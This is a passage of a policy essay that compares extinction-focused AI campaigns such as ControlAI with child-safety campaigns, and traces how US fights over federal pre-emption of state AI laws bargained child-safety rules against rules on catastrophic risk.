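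The statement is more cautious than ControlAI's public message. It reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and executives have called extinction risk a global priority. It directly states that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding rules. A politician can sign it without personally predicting extinction or supporting a ban on superintelligence. García Martínez explains that ControlAI, which raises its main concern from the start, moved on to its main demand, a prohibition, as politicians came to understand the issue.

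About half of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign went on to sign. That rate is high, but politicians who accept a meeting are probably more interested than those who refuse. There is also no comparison with similar politicians who heard about present harms from the same staff.

The nearest comparison comes from a critic in the discussion of Alfour's article, who counted 35 MPs among the 112 signatories at the time. A parliamentary motion of 3 February 2026 about chatbots, children and emotional attachment had 33. The campaign that named extinction therefore attracted about as many MPs as that motion. However, signing such a motion commits an MP to very little, and the two campaigns may have required very different amounts of work.

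lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it was among the fastest. The post's authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. Their closest comparison is Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill and recruited 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. That is about 45 a year, against 94 a year for ControlAI.

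However, Zero Hour's total includes 192 MPs, while ControlAI's includes about 46. MPs have the most power over legislation, and both campaigns recruited about 35 of them a year. Matching Zero Hour's rate is still an achievement for ControlAI, because its subject was less familiar. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in a year, but it had far more public support.

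ControlAI probably gained signatures more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that its message was spreading "faster and faster". ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025, after about a year, which is roughly eight a month. It added about 25 over the next five months, or five a month, and in August its home page still gave the total as "over 125" (ControlAI). The site may have been out of date, or staff may have been spending more time on existing supporters.

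Public pressure accounts for few of the signatures. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that people sent more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers through the group's tools. lgonza reports that British subscribers sent just over 10,000 emails and estimates that these produced five to ten signatories. Most of the support seems to have come from direct meetings, so it is evidence about persuading politicians but only weak evidence about public concern.

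Signatories' later actions matter more than their number. The critic searched for statements by five signatories chosen at random and found that one had spoken about superintelligence. The other four had said nothing about AI or had discussed deepfakes, the Grok scandal or data centres. Five people are too few to represent all 125 signatories, but anyone could extend the search to the rest.

ControlAI can point to some action in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium on superintelligence. On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report that considered superintelligence as a possible cause. Eleven other MPs co-sponsored it, but the Commons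 had not considered it by early May.

Campaigners on specific harms got more legislation in the same period, which gave ministers their new powers over chatbots in April. But those powers followed the Grok scandal and may never apply to loss of control. Neither approach had produced a British law against catastrophic AI risk.

Lack of access to ministers may be a bigger obstacle than wording. lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. A statement signed mostly by backbenchers and peers would struggle to overcome that difference in access, however it described the danger.

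ControlAI could test its approach more directly by randomly assigning politicians to hear about either extinction or present harms first. With 160 meetings split equally, it could reliably detect a difference of about 22 percentage points in the share who sign. It would also need to check months later whether politicians in each group had mentioned superintelligence in public. Both briefings would have to include extinction to comply with ControlAI's own rule about honesty.

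### Different groups with different messages

Some groups in a movement can talk about children while others warn of extinction, so the movement does not have to choose one message. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that groups with extreme demands or tactics bring to their moderate allies. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate American civil rights organisations received more money as radical Black groups became prominent in the 1960s. White donors may have seen the moderates as a safer alternative, but they were also responding to riots, new laws and the wider success of the movement.

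Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people, who read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights or climate movement. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as property damage, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by contrast. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

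A later study suggests that the same thing can happen outside an experiment. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, blocked a motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The researchers did not randomly assign who heard about the protest, so some other difference between people could explain the change. Several of the researchers worked at Social Change Lab, which later ran the British message trial.

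ControlAI has a radical goal but uses conventional tactics such as briefings and emails, so, based on the experimental evidence, its warnings are unlikely to make a child-safety group look more moderate. The radical tactics that did help moderates can also reduce support for the movement that uses them, as Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 when they studied extreme protests.

Violence would be even riskier for a young movement whose groups most people cannot tell apart. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and others blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". A family group that had signed a declaration alongside PauseAI might then be blamed for an attack that neither group had supported.

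Even a positive radical flank effect would not necessarily raise concern about catastrophe. In these studies the moderate group benefited, so the AI equivalent would be more support for child-safety campaigners. To measure the effect on concern about catastrophe, an experiment would have to show people a child-safety group, a group that warns about extinction, or both, and then ask which group they support and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

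## How child-safety rules are bargained against rules on catastrophic risk

Child-safety groups can protect rules on catastrophic risk without meaning to. If Congress threatens to override every state AI law, parents who defend a chatbot law also defend all the others. But those parents have little reason to object if Congress spares the chatbot law and overrides the rest. American politicians have tried both approaches since 2025 in a dispute over pre-emption, in which a federal rule overrides or bars state laws on the same subject.

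### An invented vote

Suppose a chamber of 100 senators is voting on a pre-emption bill. All the numbers here are invented.

- 30 senators support pre-emption whatever else the bill contains.
- 8 support it unless the bill also puts new duties on online platforms.
- 24 oppose it only because it would block state child-safety laws.
- 6 would accept it in return for a new federal child-safety law.
- 32 always oppose it.

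| What the bill does | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks all state AI laws | 38 | 62 |
| Exempts state child-safety laws | 62 | 38 |
| Exempts them, but half of the 24 distrust the exemption | 50 | 50 |
| Exempts them and adds a federal child-safety law | 60 | 40 |

When the bill blocks all state rules, 24 senators who have no interest in catastrophic risk vote against it, which saves the state rules on that risk. Once the bill exempts child-safety rules, all 24 vote for it and the catastrophic-risk rules are blocked, although nobody has changed their mind about the danger. A poll of the senators' concern, or of their voters', would show no difference between the two votes.

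Larger concessions do not always win more votes. Adding a federal child-safety law, for example, gains six senators but loses eight. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes to end debate, while a budget bill needs only a simple majority. The version that splits the Senate 50–50 would therefore fail as an ordinary bill but could pass in a budget bill with the vice-president's tie-breaking vote.

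### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to keep the ban in the Senate's version, which tied it to federal money for broadband. The Senate voted 99–1 in the early hours of 1 July to remove the ban (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

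The ban's opponents had little else in common. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Democratic side, lists as opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Tech Policy Press reported that unions, consumer groups and religious organisations also objected. Megan Garcia wrote to senators that the ban would let companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". In Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025), the group's founder said the Senate had done the right thing for children and families.

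The ban that Garcia and Common Sense Media opposed would have made chatbot laws unenforceable. It would have done the same to the bills on catastrophic risk that legislators in California and New York were then working on.

The vote nearly went differently. The previous weekend, Cruz had agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children or performers. Blackburn then withdrew, citing problems with the wording, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban entirely. Critics had pointed out that states might be unable to enforce even the exempted laws if those laws put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Cantwell said the compromise did nothing to protect children (IAPP).

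Cruz claimed the compromise would have passed easily if Blackburn had supported it. He had a reason to exaggerate, but Common Sense Media's founder, who was on the other side, also said that only hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive. Once the ban was clearly going to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it. The 99 votes therefore greatly overstate how many senators would have defended state AI laws against a better-written exemption.

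Child safety also wasn't the only reason for the defeat. Axios (2025) reports that some Republicans valued their own states' AI rules and disliked the risk to popular internet grants. To separate these motives, researchers could run a survey experiment that randomly assigns state legislators to read about a pre-emption bill with or without a child-safety exemption, then asks how they would want their senators to vote. With 200 legislators in each group, the survey could reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points.

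### California's strict and modest bills

California's record shows little sign of a trade between child-safety rules and rules on catastrophic risk. On each subject, the legislature passed a strict bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed and a more modest one that he signed.

| Subject | Strict bill, vetoed | Modest bill, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 1047, September 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
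| Children and chatbots | AB 1064, October 2025 | SB 243, October 2025 |

SB 1047 would have made developers liable if they failed to guard against "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign against it by the technology industry. OpenAI opposed the bill.

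In his veto message, quoted in The Hill, Newsom warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. This is the complacency hypothesis applied to a law on catastrophic risk. Critics can raise the same objection to any AI law, since every law leaves something out.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out SB 1047's broad liability for harm.

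SB 243 came two weeks after SB 53. It requires companies to monitor chatbot conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and take steps to prevent self-harm (CalMatters, 2025), and to give children regular reminders. Newsom announced it with other measures for children, including age verification and social media warnings (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership*, 2025).

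Many child-safety groups had wanted AB 1064 instead, which would have kept companion chatbots away from under-18s unless companies met strict conditions. Newsom thought the bill was so broad that it might amount to a total ban for minors (F3 Law's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, 2025). Lima-Strong concludes that he largely sided with technology groups, which had lobbied aggressively (*Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, 2025).

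The industry was therefore bargaining over how strict each law would be. Child-safety groups did not get their preferred bill in exchange for a weaker SB 53, and SB 53 was already law when Newsom decided on that bill. Not everyone treated SB 243 as a final settlement, and two supporters called it a "first step" in a press release from the office of its author, Senator Padilla.

### What the executive order exempts

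After the Senate vote and a second failed attempt in Congress, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing two of his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflict with his policy. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), their draft may not propose pre-empting lawful state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. Catastrophic risk is not on that list, although the advisers may add other topics.

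The exception for child-safety laws applies only to the proposed legislation. The order also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and deny some broadband money to states that have them. Neither instruction exempts child-safety laws.

State rules on catastrophic risk are more exposed to the order than child-safety rules are. The order asks the Commerce Department to identify laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose or report information. It also asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Both requests could affect SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information.

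An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so these instructions depend on courts, agencies and Congress. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

### What the White House offered children

The White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of proposals for Congress, on 20 March 2026. The framework begins with child safety. It recommends age checks, better parental controls, and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm on AI services that minors are likely to use.

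The framework says much less about catastrophic risk. It recommends that national security agencies have enough technical expertise to understand the most capable models and plan for any dangers, partly by consulting the developers, but it would put no corresponding duty on the developers themselves. It also opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules and says states should not be allowed to regulate AI development. If Congress followed these recommendations, California could lose SB 53 without any federal replacement, while children would get some new federal protection.

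The framework's exemption for children also seems narrower than the order's. The order exempted state AI laws on child safety, whereas the framework exempts "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as a ban on child sexual abuse material. SB 243 was written for chatbots, so it may not qualify. But the framework also mentions "particular laws to protect children", so lawyers could dispute whether SB 243 is exempt.

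Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, calls the December promise to children a political concession after the defeats in Congress. In *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (Carson, 2026), he objects that the framework would let states punish people who share abuse images but not regulate how companies build the models. He also notes that the framework advises Congress against open-ended liability, which could rule out a "duty of care", a legal requirement that platforms take reasonable steps to prevent harm to children.

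America First Policy Institute's *An America First Federal AI Framework*, which supports the order, argues that federal law should treat child safety and transparency differently from Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests two motives for the administration's separate treatment of child safety in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, and both could be true. The administration may recognise the growing support for protecting children from AI, or it may be using a popular subject to make pre-emption more acceptable.

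### The Alliance for a Better Future

Three days after the framework appeared, conservative groups announced a new organisation, the Alliance for a Better Future (2026), to press for stronger protections. It grew out of earlier campaigns on children's online safety. Its policy council has members from nine organisations, including the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

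The Alliance said it intended to spend at least $10 million in 2026, but its launch statement named no donors. It would have far less money than Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules and has $100 million in backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others, according to Gorge News Center.

The Alliance wants safeguards for children, workers and creators, and wants companies held responsible for harm. It also accuses AI companies of trying to eliminate state protections. It does not demand a halt to superintelligence. Janet Kelly, its chief executive, told Fox News that great AI with American values was possible.

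Its launch video includes the question, "Are we going to control AI, or is AI going to control us?" ControlAI could use the same slogan, but the video then covers grieving families, suicide notes and online predators. Like the AP-NORC poll's question about human control, the slogan could refer to either harm to children or catastrophic risk.

The Alliance's early March poll is weak evidence of public support for rules on catastrophic risk. In it, 77% of likely voters preferred a candidate who supports innovation with safeguards, especially for minors, while 13% preferred one who says the United States cannot restrict AI because of China. Few people would choose the second candidate as described. The other published questions covered suicide, inaccurate information and corporate influence.

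Some of the Alliance's members might accept a deal that overrode state AI laws but exempted those protecting children. Others might refuse because they distrust AI companies or want to preserve the states' powers. The July 2025 vote showed that conservative groups would defend state AI laws in general when child safety was at stake, but not what they would do once children's laws were reliably exempted.

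### Trading pre-emption for a child-safety package

By March 2026 the White House and House Republicans were considering attaching pre-emption to a group of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 ban, was drafting a bill that combined pre-emption with protections for children, creators, conservatives and communities (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Her new position was consistent with her objection in 2025 to blocking state laws before Congress had passed its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

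Blackburn's talks with the White House in June covered KOSA, age checks in app stores and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from unauthorised digital copies of themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that free-speech groups objected. Blackburn's office said the package would override state AI laws only on subjects it covered, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*.

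Under that limit, a federal package about children and deepfakes would override some state laws on those subjects but leave SB 53, which deals with neither, in force. Child-safety groups could then have more to lose than campaigners against catastrophic risk, the reverse of the expected result. The outcome depends on the wording of the pre-emption clause as well as the subject of the new federal law.

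Disagreements about child safety itself also made the trade difficult. In June the House passed its own package without KOSA's duty of care. Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* reports that Blackburn and her Democratic co-author called the House package "dead on arrival". In early August a Senate committee advanced the stronger KOSA and several bills on chatbots and AI toys. The two chambers still had to agree on child-safety rules before they could trade them for pre-emption.

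### Trading state rules for federal ones

Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a different exchange in a draft released on 4 June, which would block state laws on AI development for three years and replace them with federal duties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful action by an AI system without meaningful human oversight. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

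California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that analysts traced parts of the draft to laws from California, New York and Illinois. State rules can therefore shape the federal rules that override them. But the draft's auditing and transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

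On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but would preserve state protections for minors (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). This is close to the second row of the invented vote, because defenders of child-safety laws would keep what they cared about. Unlike in that row, supporters of rules on catastrophic risk would get federal rules in return.

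The November elections strengthened Trahan's position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version based on "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stronger state laws would remain in force. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

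Trahan's new version would remove much of the reason to trade one kind of law for the other. SB 243 and SB 53 could both survive wherever they were stricter than federal law. Companies would gain less because they would still have to follow different state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether the industry would accept this arrangement.

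Democrats cannot pass it alone because they are four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. To win each other's votes, they and Republicans could again offer an exemption or a new law for children. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing in September to regulate AI development but did not expect quick progress. At the start of December, Congress had still not enacted a general pre-emption of state AI laws.

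### What companies gain from child-safety rules

Companies give several reasons for supporting child-safety rules. In September 2025, after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman wrote that minors need significant protection and that the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. Meta has supported age checks in app stores, arguing that parents want one place to approve what their children download. Apple and Google, which run the largest stores, would then have to do more of the work of checking ages.

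Companies also want consistent rules. Altman told senators in 2025 that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation. At a debate on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said that some state laws require age verification while limiting the personal data companies can use for it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He argued that such conflicts are especially costly for small firms. His group estimates that federal pre-emption of state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity.

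Supporting a child-safety rule can also help a company avoid a stricter one. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, its sponsor, Common Sense Media, proposed a California ballot measure on child-safety rules for AI. OpenAI filed a competing measure. In January 2026 they combined the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI promised $10 million for the campaign.

The joint proposal by OpenAI and Common Sense Media included age checks, parental controls, limits on advertising to children and independent safety audits. It also addressed chatbots that encourage emotional dependence, but not weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. OpenAI avoided an expensive public fight with a well-known children's group and gained a say in the wording, while Common Sense Media gained a wealthy partner. Both could benefit in these ways and still sincerely want to protect children.

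Age checks and safer settings for teenagers mostly affect one group of customers. A strict rule on catastrophic risk might delay a company's most powerful model for everyone, so the company could reasonably prefer child-safety rules even if it took both dangers seriously. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with this. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so companies do not all use child safety as a substitute for rules on larger risks.

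The best evidence of a deliberate trade would be a company offering to support a child-safety law only if legislators weakened or dropped a rule on catastrophic risk. The joint proposal in California contained no such condition. Passing a children's law might still benefit companies if legislators then felt less pressure to pass another AI law, but the companies' support for the children's law would not prove that they had planned this.

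### Which states passed narrow laws first

States that pass chatbot laws should be slower to regulate catastrophic risk if narrow laws reduce demand for broader ones, and faster if narrow laws build momentum for them. The table compares four states and counts any law about companion or mental-health chatbots as narrow, even if it also covers adults.

| State | Narrow chatbot law | Law on catastrophic risk |
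|---|---|---|
| California | SB 243, October 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
| New York | Companion-chatbot rules, May 2025 | RAISE Act, December 2025 |
| Illinois | Limits on AI therapy, August 2025 | Among the state models for the June 2026 House draft |
| Utah | Mental-health chatbot law, March 2025 | HB 286 failed in 2026 |

New York passed the RAISE Act seven months after approving chatbot rules in its state budget. The chatbot rules did not block the Act, and they probably did little to bring it about, since the legislature was already considering it when it approved them. California's SB 53, which covers the same subject as the RAISE Act, seems to have mattered more, as Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated changes that brought the Act closer to it.

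Utah's broader bill, HB 286, covered both child safety and catastrophic risk, so its failure may not be a case of complacency, even though the state's narrower law passed. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans, and plans to protect children if minors were likely to use their popular chatbots (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 15 days.

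A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told a state senator that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Including child-safety rules in the bill had not protected its rules on catastrophic risk, even though the president had promised in his order to exempt child-safety laws from his proposed legislation. The bill's failure is better evidence of federal pressure than of whether Utah's voters or legislators felt they had done enough.

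The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so his work on AI evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him. Fiefia would leave children's online safety to the states and have Congress deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes a broad federal override. His position shows that the states and Congress can divide the two subjects without trading away rules on one to get rules on the other.

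Four states are too few to establish whether narrow laws help or delay broader ones. Of the three that passed a chatbot law first, two have a law or model on catastrophic risk, and a different decision in Utah would have made it all three. The states also differ in party control, wealth, the size of their AI industries and the skill of their legislators. California and New York might have regulated catastrophic risk early regardless of what they did about chatbots.

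The order also depends on what counts as a narrow law. California passed laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material in 2024, a year before SB 53, so it would move to the narrow-first group if the table included them. The trade group's economist counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. If nearly every state had passed some law on deepfakes, children or fraud before anyone regulated catastrophic risk, almost no states would be left for comparison.
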